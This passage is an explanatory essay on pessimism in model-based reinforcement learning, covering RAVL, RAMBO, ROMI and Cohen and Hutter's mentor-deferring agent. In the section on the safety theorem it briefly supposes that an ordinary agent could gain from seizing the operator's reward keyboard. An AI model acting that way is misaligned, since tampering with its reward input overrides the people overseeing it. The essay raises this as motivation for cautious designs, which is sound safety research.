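Suppose the network's initial value estimate at an edge-of-reach state is 50 too high. The error passes back to earlier states, and with a discount factor of 0.99 about 96% of it reaches the state four steps earlier. The policy then moves toward the edge because the estimated value there is high. Because one network estimates all the values, raising the estimates near the edge tends to raise the estimate at the edge too, and the cycle repeats. In the benchmark runs without a penalty, the estimated values grew beyond 10 billion.

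The rewards were also too small for model exploitation to have caused this explosion in the original setting, with a learned model. At a discount factor of 0.99, a value is at most 100 times the largest reward per step, so a value of 10 billion would require rewards of about 100 million. Sims and colleagues found that the average rewards policies received per step on three tasks were no higher in the learned models (4.89, 2.37 and 3.96) than in the true simulator (5.01, 2.44 and 3.96).

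Sims and colleagues isolated the mechanism in a simpler experiment, in which a point moved around a plane according to exactly known rules. Rollouts lasted 10 steps and the real task 30. The estimated values exploded, and the policy moved to an arbitrary place at the edge regardless of the rewards. When they substituted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states used in training, the policy learned the task.

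Nobody knows the correct values in a real task, so RAVL estimates them cautiously. It trains several value networks, ten in most of the tasks, and builds each update on the lowest of their estimates:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\min_i\ Q^i(s',\pi(s'))$$

The planner with five models used the same rule, but here the ensemble consists of value estimates, and there may be only one world model. The value networks disagree most at edge-of-reach states because they have not been trained there, so taking the minimum lowers the estimates most at the states that need the penalty.

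With the true simulator, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine tasks. With learned models, it roughly matched the best earlier methods and took about 70% less computing time than MOBILE. Sims and colleagues retuned one of RAVL's settings for the true simulator, while the corresponding setting in the penalty methods had no effect. This gave RAVL a small advantage, but too small to explain a gap between scores of 7 and 101.

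### What the penalties were preventing

Sims and colleagues conclude that the earlier penalties worked largely by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the recorded data, where the model's uncertainty is also high, so penalizing uncertainty keeps the policy away from them. MOPO's penalty correlated moderately with the disagreement among RAVL's value networks (0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three tasks), so the two overlap only partly.

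This weakens the evidence from the 2020 experiments. When a policy fails without a penalty and succeeds with one, the penalty may have prevented model exploitation, exploding value estimates, or both. The result applies most directly to MOPO and similar methods, which learn values from short rollouts. Kidambi and colleagues optimized their policies with a different algorithm, the natural policy gradient, so runs of the shared procedure do not show that MOReL as published would collapse with a perfect model.

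Model exploitation is still a real problem. The Doom controller and the planners that Tian and colleagues tested failed for reasons that did not require edge-of-reach states, and Lu and colleagues found policies whose total reward the learned models overestimated. D4RL's models are very accurate over short rollouts, as Sims and colleagues acknowledge, so exploitation matters less there than it might elsewhere. On a harder benchmark where the policy sees only images, they got better results by combining RAVL with a penalty on model uncertainty than with RAVL alone.

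MOPO's guarantee also still holds, but it assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy in the penalized model, and truncated rollouts violate that assumption. A planner that miscalculates the values will fail even if its ambiguity set contains only the true world.

### Single models, credal ensembles and filtered rollouts

An ensemble may not be necessary if one model can estimate its own errors accurately. Benechehab and colleagues replaced MOPO's ensemble with a single autoregressive model, which predicts the components of the next state one at a time and uses the earlier predictions to make each later one. It can therefore learn how components depend on each other, as the sine and cosine of the same angle do. The researchers report better performance on D4RL than with ensembles, and conclude that calibration matters most, meaning that the predicted spread of the next state matches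 the actual errors.

The result supports treating disagreement as only one way to estimate error. It is less clear that the result would hold in a stochastic environment, where the spread of a single model's predictions reflects both the environment's randomness and the model's uncertainty from limited data. Some of the improvement could also come from better suppression of edge-of-reach states, because the comparison uses D4RL and a MOPO-style procedure.

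Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, change the source of disagreement in the ensemble. They argue that differences between networks with different random starts mainly reflect the randomness of training, so they train each network for a different degree of mismatch between the training data and later data. During training, an adversary reweights the examples to make the network's loss as high as possible, giving each example up to $1/\delta$ times its normal weight. Setting $\delta = 1$ gives ordinary training, while $\delta = 0.5$ trains the network to minimize its average loss on the half of the examples with the highest loss.

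For each input, the lowest and highest probabilities that the networks give each class define a credal set. This ensemble outperformed earlier credal methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at deciding when to withhold a medical classification. Wang and colleagues did not test it in planning. The networks' disagreement should be more meaningful than disagreement from random initialization, but the adversary can only reweight recorded examples, so unrecorded outcomes still get no weight.

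Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use disagreement to filter rollouts in DreamerV3, a widely used system that learns a compressed world model from images and trains its policy inside that model. They train a group of small networks to predict the next observation in compressed form. A simulated step counts as risky if the networks' disagreement is well above the running average for that point in a rollout. The policy does not learn from rollouts with too many risky steps.

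Unlike MOPO, this system continues to collect data, and it gives the policy a bonus for visiting places where the networks disagree, so disagreement is both rewarded and a reason for exclusion. In a driving simulator, the system's episode reward was 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, and it drove 502 meters instead of 391. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but if crash intensity accumulates over an episode, the two systems were about equal per meter driven. The driving scores reflect both the bonus and the filter, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

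The filter also has a weakness that MOPO's penalty lacks. Its threshold depends on the average disagreement in recent rollouts, so if most of those rollouts are unreliable, the average rises and the unreliable steps no longer stand out.

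## RAMBO: a learned world model trained against its own planner

Penalties like MOPO's need an estimate of the world model's error, and an ensemble cannot detect an error that all its networks share. In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) search for the worst model directly, without this estimate. Their algorithm, RAMBO, trains the world model to lower the value of the current policy while still predicting the recorded data, and trains the policy to raise its value in that model. This is a zero-sum game between the model and the policy.

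RAMBO adapts robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017 for policies that learn in a simulator. In that method a second policy, the adversary, learns to disturb the first, for example by applying forces to a robot. Other versions let the adversary add noise to the robot's actions or occasionally take control. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy and improving the adversary's. RAMBO replaces the second policy with the learned model, whose "action" is the next state and reward.

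### The ambiguity set

Rigter and colleagues start from a maximin problem that Uehara and Sun had already analyzed in theory:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{M}}\ V_P(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{M}=\Bigl\{P:\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\mathrm{TV}\bigl(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\bigr)^2\bigr]\le\varepsilon\Bigr\}$$

Here $V_P(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $P$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the record, $\hat P$ is the model that fits the record best, and $\varepsilon$ is the radius. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event.

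The limit applies to the average over the record, so the adversary can concentrate its changes on a few recorded steps. With a million recorded steps and a radius of 0.0001, it could completely replace the predictions for 100 of them. Outside the record, a model in the set can predict anything, so the worst case there is as bad as the rewards allow. Because one limit covers all states together, the set is not rectangular and the robust Bellman equation does not apply. Rigter and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the worst model in the set.

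Taken literally, the set is also far too large for a robot with continuous actions. If the record contains a push of 0.30 newtons but none of 0.31, nothing in the formula limits the predictions for 0.31. The hypothesis class does limit them, because a neural network of moderate size tends to give similar predictions for similar inputs. The real ambiguity set therefore depends on the network as much as on the radius.

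### Two guarantees

Uehara and Sun's first result compares the maximin policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$. With high probability,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{c_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}\,\sqrt{e}$$

where $V$ is the true value, $c_1$ is a constant, and $e$ collects several error terms, one of which is inversely proportional to the number of recorded steps. $C_{\pi^*}$ measures how well the record covers $\pi^*$. It is at most the largest ratio between how often $\pi^*$ visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the record. If a policy spends 5% of its time on pairs that make up 0.05% of the record, the ratio is 100 and the bound can be ten times looser.

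The guarantee is therefore useful only for policies that the dataset covers well, and it needs a lot of data. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound's $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ factor is 10,000. No policy is worth more than 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the other factors must multiply to less than 0.01 for the bound to rule anything out.

The second result is that, with high probability, a policy's value under the worst model in the set is no higher than its true value. Both results assume realizability. The second holds because, under that assumption, the true world is very likely to be in the set.

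Both results are about expected value. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that planning for the worst expected value makes a policy averse to uncertainty about how the world works but neutral toward randomness in it. That suits a policy that runs many times, because good and bad luck average out, but it is less useful to someone who can run the policy only once.

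### How the model learns to be pessimistic

To lower the policy's value, RAMBO needs to know which way to change the model's weights, $\phi$. Rigter and colleagues derive this from the following formula, which they call the model gradient:

$$\nabla_\phi V_\phi(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(r+\gamma V_\phi(s')-Q_\phi(s,a)\bigr)\,\nabla_\phi\log\hat P_\phi(s',r\mid s,a)\Bigr]$$

The average is over steps simulated with the current policy and model. The first factor is the value of one simulated step's outcome minus the value that the planner's value network predicted for that state and action. The second factor is the change in weights that would make the outcome more likely. Training moves the weights against the product of these factors, so better-than-predicted outcomes become less likely and worse-than-predicted ones more likely. If the value network predicts 10 and a simulated step is worth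 12, training makes that outcome less likely.

On its own, this would let the model drift away from the facts, so RAMBO minimizes a combined loss:

$$\text{loss}(\phi)=\lambda\,V_\phi(\pi)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\hat P_\phi(s'_i,r_i\mid s_i,a_i)$$

The second term, an average over the $N$ recorded steps, is the ordinary loss for fitting the recorded data. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adversary. When $\lambda$ is small, the second term dominates for recorded state-action pairs, but elsewhere only the first term directly affects the predictions.

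The training loop runs as follows.

1. Train seven networks on the record in the ordinary way and keep the five that best predict held-out steps.
2. Simulate rollouts of two or five steps from recorded states, using one of the five networks, picked at random, for each rollout.
3. Update the policy and the value network 1,000 times on equal numbers of recorded and simulated steps.
4. Update the world model 1,000 times with the combined loss.
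5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 rounds.

Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-dimensional problem in which higher states give higher rewards. The recorded actions lie between −0.3 and 0.3. An ordinary model extrapolated that an action near 1 would lead to the highest state, so the policy chose that action. After 15 rounds of RAMBO, the model still fitted the data in the recorded range but predicted low states outside it. The policy then chose about 0.3, the best recorded action.

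RAMBO could in principle help the warehouse robot whose networks all predict a flat floor beyond the loading dock, because it does not need the networks to disagree. It pushes every network toward low-valued predictions beyond the concrete, so the robot would have reason to stay on the concrete even if no network ever predicted a fall.

RAMBO's pessimism builds up gradually because its model starts as an ordinary fit to the data. Rigter and colleagues compared it with COMBO, which lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions from the start, on a one-step problem whose best action is worth 1.5 on average. RAMBO averaged 1.49 and COMBO 1.41. In the COMBO run they examined, the policy had settled on a mediocre action from the dataset because the estimated values of nearby actions were already so low that small changes looked harmful.

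### Why the guarantees do not carry over

RAMBO replaces each part of the maximin problem with something easier to compute. In theory, the weight on the fitting term rises until the model is within the radius. Rigter and colleagues fix $\lambda$ instead, because this worked well with little tuning. With $\lambda$ fixed, it is unknown which radius it corresponds to or whether the final model lies inside the intended set. They also replace the total variation distance with the ordinary fitting loss, which is simpler to implement.

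The search for the worst model is approximate too. Gradient descent can stop well short of the minimum, so the model's value may not be a lower bound on the true value. The value estimates that guide the search come from a neural network trained on short rollouts, which exposes them to the edge-of-reach problem. In Rigter and colleagues' tests, the estimates diverged on three of eighteen tasks with two-step rollouts and $\lambda = 0.0003$.

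Realizability is also doubtful, because each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and so cannot represent two separate outcomes, such as a robot staying on a ledge or falling off it.

### Results on D4RL

RAMBO averaged 68.9 on twelve D4RL tasks with simulated robots, compared with 64.4 for MOReL, 64.1 for COMBO and 34 for MOPO. CQL, the best method without a world model, averaged 64.0.

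RAMBO's figure is probably too high because of the optimizer's curse. Rigter and colleagues tested three settings on each task in the real environment and reported the best of the three from those same runs. They also tried choosing the setting without such tests, by picking the one with the lowest and steadiest value estimates, and then reran it with fresh random seeds. This version averaged 65.5, about one point above MOReL, a difference well within the variation between runs.

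RAMBO did worse than most of its competitors when half the training data came from an expert. It did much worse on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. RAMBO reached the goal in 11% of attempts on average over six mazes. MOPO and MOReL never reached it, but IQL, which has no world model, did so in 63% of attempts.

Earlier work suggested that model-based methods fail in the mazes because they stray from the recorded behavior and hit the walls. Rigter points out that a pessimistic model should prevent this, and does not settle whether the learned model is too inaccurate or the limitation is more fundamental. The result suggests to me that RAMBO's adversary is much weaker than the one in the theory.

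### How much the adversary contributes

Without adversarial training but with the same rollout lengths, RAMBO's average score on the twelve robot tasks fell from 68.9 to 57.9. However, one of the three settings Rigter and colleagues tried already had $\lambda=0$, and it was the best on four of the tasks. The published scores for five-step rollouts allow a more direct comparison, and the table averages them over the four records for each robot.

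| Robot | No adversary ($\lambda=0$) | Adversary ($\lambda=0.0003$) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| Hopping robot | 44.2 | 72.7 |
| Two-legged walker | 58.6 | 42.7 |
| All three | 57.0 | 61.7 |

The adversary helped the hopping robot a great deal, made no real difference to the runner, and seems to have hurt the walker, although the walker's scores varied widely between runs. The average gain of five points therefore combines large effects in both directions, and Rigter and colleagues had nothing in the record from which to predict which robot would benefit.

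Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, question whether the adversary does anything useful. They ran RAMBO on nine D4RL tasks with five values of $\lambda$. Scores and value estimates hardly changed for $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.005. At 0.05 and 0.1, value estimates fell to very large negative numbers on the runner's "medium-expert" dataset and collapsed similarly on other tasks. The adversarial loss gradients exploded on two of the nine tasks at 0.05 and on seven at 0.1. Rigter and colleagues had already warned that training can become unstable when $\lambda$ is too high.

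The first finding conflicts with the hopping robot's results. On its "mixed" record, Rigter and colleagues' scores rose from 36.7 to 93.5 when $\lambda$ increased from 0 to 0.0003. Qiao and colleagues used a different implementation and trained for one million steps instead of two million, which may explain the difference, though neither paper settles this. Even a tiny $\lambda$ may still have a substantial effect, because nothing in the loss directly opposes the adversary away from the record, so small changes can add up over many updates.

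The second finding is more damaging because it means that $\lambda$ does not work as a radius, since raising it a little does not produce a slightly more cautious policy. Qiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model gradient, which drives the model toward regions where the value drops sharply. The process probably reinforces itself, because the value network learns low values from the adversary's simulated steps, and the adversary then uses those values to find still worse steps.

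### ROMI: from a set of models to a neighborhood of states

Qiao and colleagues propose a replacement called ROMI. Its ambiguity set limits how far predicted next states may move, using the Wasserstein distance that the investor used for distributions of returns. They claim that the worst expected value over this set can be computed by taking each next state that the best-fitting model predicts, finding the lowest value within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it, and averaging these lowest values. This replaces the search over models with a search over a small neighborhood of states.

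In practice, ROMI takes each recorded step, draws ten random points $\tilde s_i$ near the recorded next state, and looks up their values. The loss for that step is

$$\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\bigl[V(\hat s')\bigr]-\min_i V(\tilde s_i)\Bigr)^2$$

so the model should predict a next state about as bad as the worst of the ten.

The claimed equality does not hold in general. Suppose the best-fitting model puts the warehouse robot 10 centimeters from the edge of the loading dock, and its value is 100 anywhere on the dock and 0 if it falls. With a radius of 1 centimeter, every point in the neighborhood is on the dock, so the lowest value is 100. But the Wasserstein distance is an average, so the set also contains a model in which the robot goes over the edge 10% of the time, for an expected value of 90. The neighborhood therefore leaves out rare, distant disasters that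 the set includes.

The loss above constrains only the value of the predicted state, so a model trained on it alone could predict a state that is nothing like the real one. Qiao and colleagues therefore train the model to fit the recorded steps, weighting each step between 0.5 and 2. A second network sets these weights so that the fitted model has a low value loss.

This makes training more stable but limits the pessimism. The D4RL simulators are deterministic, and a flexible model can fit a recorded step regardless of its weight, so the weights matter mainly where the model cannot fit every step. Larger radii did lower ROMI's value estimates, but nothing collapsed even at a radius of 10, a thousand times the smallest one tested. The narrow range of weights may partly explain this.

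ROMI also differs from RAMBO in where it applies pessimism. RAMBO's adversary can change the model most outside the dataset, while ROMI's loss covers only transitions in the dataset and relies on the network to generalize to others. Qiao and colleagues chose this to avoid arbitrarily low values for unfamiliar actions. ROMI therefore approximates the maximin rule least well where a planner is most likely to exploit the model.

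Its benchmark scores are nevertheless better than RAMBO's. The table gives averages from Qiao and colleagues' experiments, except for the last figure, which is IQL's result in RAMBO's AntMaze comparison. The NeoRL benchmark uses records from more cautious policies.

| Benchmark | RAMBO | MOBILE | ROMI | Best method without a world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, twelve robot tasks | 67.0 | 71.5 | 79.5 | 59.2 |
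| NeoRL, nine robot tasks | 42.5 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 51.8 |
| AntMaze, six mazes | 15.8 | 28.9 | 31.1 | 63.0 |

ROMI's lead over MOBILE, which penalizes uncertainty, depends on how long the methods are trained. Qiao and colleagues stopped every method after one million steps, while MOBILE's designers used three million. On the nine tasks that Sims and colleagues used, the MOBILE scores they report average 96.7, compared with 95.7 for ROMI.

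ROMI takes about 26% longer per round of training than RAMBO. The user also has to fix the radius before training, and Qiao and colleagues chose the best of four radii for each task by its performance. The chosen radii ranged from 0.01 to 1, so a radius that works for one robot is a poor guide to the right radius for another.

### Adversarial training without a worst case

A planner can also benefit from adversarial training unrelated to the maximin rule. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* concerns planners that start with a random sequence of actions and adjust it by following the model's gradients toward a goal. Such a planner can stray from the training data, and it can also get stuck when the predicted outcome changes erratically with the actions.

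The paper's "adversarial world modeling" makes small changes to each recorded state and action, chosen to increase the model's prediction error as much as possible, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\bigl\|f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\,a+\delta_a)-z'\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the world model, $z$ and $z'$ are compressed images of the current and next state, $a$ is the action, and $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ are the changes to $z$ and $a$, each within a fixed limit. The maximum is over inputs to one model, not over a set of models. Training still produces a single model, and the planner uses its predictions without allowing for their errors.

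A second method, "online world modeling", runs the planner's action sequences in the true simulator and adds the results to the training data. The table gives the success rates of a gradient-based planner that replans as it goes.

| Task | Original model | Online world modeling | Adversarial world modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Moving through a maze | 68% | 88% | 94% |
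| Getting past a wall | 80% | 80% | 94% |

After adversarial training of the world model, gradient-based planning matched or beat a planner that samples many action sequences, and it took a tenth of the time. But when the sampling planner followed one plan without replanning, adversarial training lowered its success rate on the wall task from 74% to 30%.

Adversarial world modeling can even work against caution. It teaches the model that a slightly different action leads to the same next state, and the paper reports good results with changes as large as a standard deviation of the recorded actions. This smooths the planner's path to its goal, but the model may then fail to predict that rolling slightly further would send a robot off the edge of a loading dock. Online world modeling avoids this problem by learning from real outcomes, but it needs either a simulator that already includes the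 drop or a robot that someone is willing to let fall.

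## Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent: caution, paralysis and the mentor

RAMBO and the ensemble methods learn from a fixed record. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that keeps learning while it acts and cannot start over after a disaster. They wanted it to avoid disasters that its designers had not thought of and so could not forbid. The agent is a mathematical idealization with unlimited computing power. This allows proofs about its behavior, but nobody could run it except with very simple models.

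The agent starts with a countable set of world models (one whose members can be listed one after another, such as all computer programs) and a prior probability for each. A model may base its predictions on everything that has happened so far, so the agent never has to be in the same situation twice. After every step, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the models by posterior probability, keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fixed share β, and follows the policy

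$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}\ V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models it kept and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is the maximin rule, with β in the role of the radius.

### One decision at different levels of pessimism

Suppose the agent chooses a treatment for a patient and has four models. The table gives the value of each treatment under each model.

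| World model | Probability | New drug | Usual drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the new drug works very well | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B: the new drug works slightly better than the usual one | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C: the new drug usually reacts badly with another medicine the patient takes | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D: the usual drug comes from a contaminated batch | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
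| Average over the models | | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

With β at 0.5, the agent keeps models A and B, which have a total probability of 0.75. The worst case is 0.7 for the new drug and 0.6 for the usual one, so the agent gives the new drug. With β at 0.95, it also keeps model C, which lowers the new drug's worst case to 0.1, so the agent gives the usual drug. It still leaves out model D because the first three models already have a total probability of 0.96.

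With β at 0.99, the agent keeps all four models. The usual drug now has a worst case of 0 and the new drug 0.1, so the agent gives no drug. That option has a value of 0.3 under every model, but the lowest average value of the three.

### The safety theorem

In their main theorem, Cohen and Hutter prove that for any event that has never happened and is within a chosen limit on complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause it. If the event does happen, it will first be caused by the mentor, a person or trusted policy that can act on the agent's behalf. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even know what it is.

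The proof uses a model $\mu_E$ that makes the same predictions as the true world $\mu$ until an event $E$ happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before $E$ therefore can't change the ratio of their probabilities. While $\mu_E$ is among the models the agent keeps, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will choose another action if one has a positive worst-case value, and will otherwise ask the mentor.

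The guarantee can fail only if the probability of $\mu_E$ drops so low that the agent stops keeping it. Misleading observations could do that, but the chance that the true world's probability ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100, and likewise for any other fraction. This gives

$$\text{probability that the guarantee fails}\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$.

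The theorem assumes that the agent's set of models contains both $\mu$ and $\mu_E$. The assumption that it contains $\mu$ is realizability, which infra-Bayesian methods try to do without. Cohen and Hutter ensure that it contains $\mu_E$ by including every model that a program can compute within given limits on time and memory, and by covering only events that a program can detect within slightly tighter limits. They also assume that real rewards never fall below some positive number. A model can predict a reward of zero, but the agent never receives one, so any reward it receives after an event refutes the model that predicted zero reward from then on.

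Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm assumes an extreme amount of computing power. It evaluates every possible future up to a horizon, which is 459 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than $10^{414}$ such futures.

We also don't know how close to 1 β would have to be. Suppose each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior probability and describing $E$ takes 50 bits. Then $\mu_E$ is about $10^{-15}$ times as probable as $\mu$. For the formula above to guarantee 99% safety, β must be within about $10^{-17}$ of 1, even if the agent is almost certain of everything else about the world. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which can greatly raise the probability of $\mu$ but can't change the ratio between the probabilities of $\mu_E$ and $\mu$. The bound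 may be loose, since other models could make the agent wary of the same event.

They also argue informally that such an agent would often outperform people. People miss many patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real, and a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit them. This argument applies to a β of 0.99 and is much weaker for the values the bound requires.

A moderate β may be enough when a plausible model already predicts that a dangerous plan will go badly. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. In one model the reward measures the operator's satisfaction, and in another it is whatever number someone types. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models values this plan no more highly than the satisfaction model does, which is presumably not much. Cohen and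 Hutter offer this argument only as motivation, and it works only because the models disagree about the reward.

### Paralysis

The models that make the agent safe can also stop it from doing anything new. If no patient has ever taken the new drug, the theory that it kills everyone who takes it fits all the data. The theory is simple, so it can have a substantial prior probability, and the agent will collect no evidence against it while avoiding the drug. The workshop owner who never patched a machine had the same problem with one unknown probability, but here every untried action has a theory of this kind.

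Even familiar actions can seem dangerous to the agent, because a model may predict that they will lead to disaster at a certain moment. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, measure how novel a moment is by the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that point, with shorter programs meaning more novelty. The millionth step is fairly novel by this measure, even if nothing unusual is happening, because a short program can halt there. If the agent gets through that step with a positive reward, the models that predicted disaster there are refuted.

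In 2003, Chris Gaskett tested a pessimistic version of Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of actions. This version, by Matthias Heger, replaces an action's estimated value whenever it finds a lower one and never raises it again, so the estimate can't recover from one unlucky step. Gaskett used a simulated walk beside a cliff in which moves had random results. He concluded that such extreme pessimism can do more harm than good, according to García and Fernández's *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

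Gaskett also tried a compromise that assumes the agent's next action will be partly its best and partly its worst, with a weight, which he also called β, on the worst. At a weight of 0.5 the method was as pessimistic as Heger's, but the agent sometimes reached the goal, which it never did with Heger's.

Heger's method plans for the worst outcome that chance could produce. Cohen and Hutter's agent, like RAMBO, takes the worst case only across models, so an occasional bad outcome would not permanently deter it from an action. However, its pessimism about an untried action lasts as long as Heger's low estimates do, unless someone else tries the action.

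### When the agent defers to the mentor

The mentor breaks the paralysis by trying things that the agent won't. The agent also assigns probabilities to models of how the mentor behaves. At each step it draws one world model and one mentor model at random according to their probabilities, and computes the value of following that mentor in that world. It lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, such as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. It also lets the mentor act if its own worst-case value is zero.

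Suppose the mentor is a doctor, and the agent is sure the doctor would give the new drug. With β at 0.5, the agent hands the decision to the doctor about 5% of the time. This rises to 13% at 0.95 and 21% at 0.99, because a more pessimistic agent assigns a lower value to its own plan.

Now suppose that β is 0.95, the doctor gives the new drug, and the patient does well. If model C assigned a good result a 10% chance and the other models assigned it 90%, C's probability falls from 0.21 to 0.03. Model D is now more probable than C, so the agent keeps A, B and D, and the new drug has the highest worst case, 0.7. The agent will then give the new drug to the next such patient on its own.

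Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

1. Suppose that some plausible pair of world model and mentor model kept predicting that the mentor would do noticeably better than the agent.
2. The agent would then keep deferring with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero, so it would see the results of the mentor's actions again and again.
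3. All the models it keeps would come to predict these results correctly, and the agent could follow the mentor's policy itself without expecting a disaster.
4. Any advantage that the mentor still seemed to have would have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting makes it negligible. This contradicts the first step.

Once the mentor no longer seems to have an advantage, the random margin is almost always too large for the agent to defer.

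The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, "heads" with a reward of 1 and "tails" with a reward of ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever β is. But as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, if a program within the complexity limit can identify such actions. It can then improve on the mentor only by choosing better among the actions the mentor might take.

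These results are about the limit and don't indicate how long learning takes. No learner can have a bound on its losses that holds in every environment, because one early mistake may be irreversible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) obtains a finite bound in environments where irreversible mistakes are possible by letting the algorithm delegate some actions to an advisor, but its analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

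The safety theorem also depends on the mentor's competence. If the mentor is a doctor who once prescribes a fatal combination of drugs, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid prescribing it, because the event has already happened.

### When doing nothing is the dangerous choice

Cohen and Hutter's agent has no built-in preference for doing nothing, which their mathematics treats like any other action. With β at 0.99, it left the patient untreated because the result was predictable, and the maximin rule ranked a certain bad result above an uncertain one that was probably much better. Doing nothing can be dangerous, since an untreated patient may die of the disease and an aircraft that stays on its present course eventually runs out of fuel.

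Suppose an autopilot is circling above a closed airport with 20 minutes of fuel left, and the only open runway is at an airport it has never used. One of its models predicts zero reward from the moment it leaves for an unfamiliar airport, so leaving has a worst-case value of 0. Suppose also that the reward is 1 per minute while flying and almost 0 after a crash, with a discount factor of 0.99 per minute. Circling until the fuel runs out then has a value of about 0.18, so the autopilot will keep circling.

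A remote pilot could help. If the agent gives a 90% probability to models in which the pilot would land safely, with a value of 1, it has about a 37% chance of deferring to the pilot in the first minute and will almost certainly defer at some point in the 20 minutes. But each deferral lasts only one step, so the agent may undo the pilot's turn a minute later if its remaining models still favor circling.

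The safety theorem offers less protection in this case than it seems to. Running out of fuel in the air would be unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent wouldn't take the action that immediately causes it. In the last minute, all its options would look catastrophic, so it would hand control to the pilot. The aircraft would then crash under the pilot's control, and the theorem's guarantee would technically hold.

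With a larger β, the agent might also keep a model in which disaster begins once there is too little fuel to reach a runway. It would then defer to the mentor while a landing was still possible. Whether it keeps that model depends on the model's prior probability, and detecting the point of no return takes more computation than detecting an empty tank.

If the radio fails, the theorem doesn't apply, because Cohen and Hutter assume that the mentor always answers in time. When every policy has a worst-case value of 0, the definition breaks the tie arbitrarily, so the agent might try the landing or fly straight into the ground.

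### A fallback that is always available

One remedy is a verified fallback policy, a simple program that engineers have checked in advance and that can take over at any moment. For the aircraft, it could be a routine that flies to the nearest runway on an approved list. It is effectively a mentor who always answers in time. However, it helps only if the aircraft has enough fuel to reach one of those runways, so the agent has to hand over control before it leaves the region where the engineers showed that the fallback works. Their check could also be wrong if their model of the aircraft is inaccurate.

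A program trained to imitate the human mentor would also always be available, but it is a riskier choice. A common way to restrain an agent is to penalize it for departing from a trusted policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the trusted policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. Their evidence is mainly theoretical, supported by an experiment with a language model.

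Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can have several mentors, either people or trusted AI policies, and a simpler rule for calling them. It maximizes its average value over all its models, not its value under the worst one. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models allow for a large loss, $-L$. When the agent's best plan has a value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

A larger $L$ makes the agent more cautious. If a plan would earn 1 at every step with probability $1-p$ and $-L$ at every step with probability $p$, its value is $1-p(1+L)$. An agent that already earns high rewards could gain little from such a plan and lose a lot. With $L=99$, an agent that earns 0.8 per step would try the plan only if $p$ were below 0.2%. The plan's value falls to −1 when $p$ is 2%.

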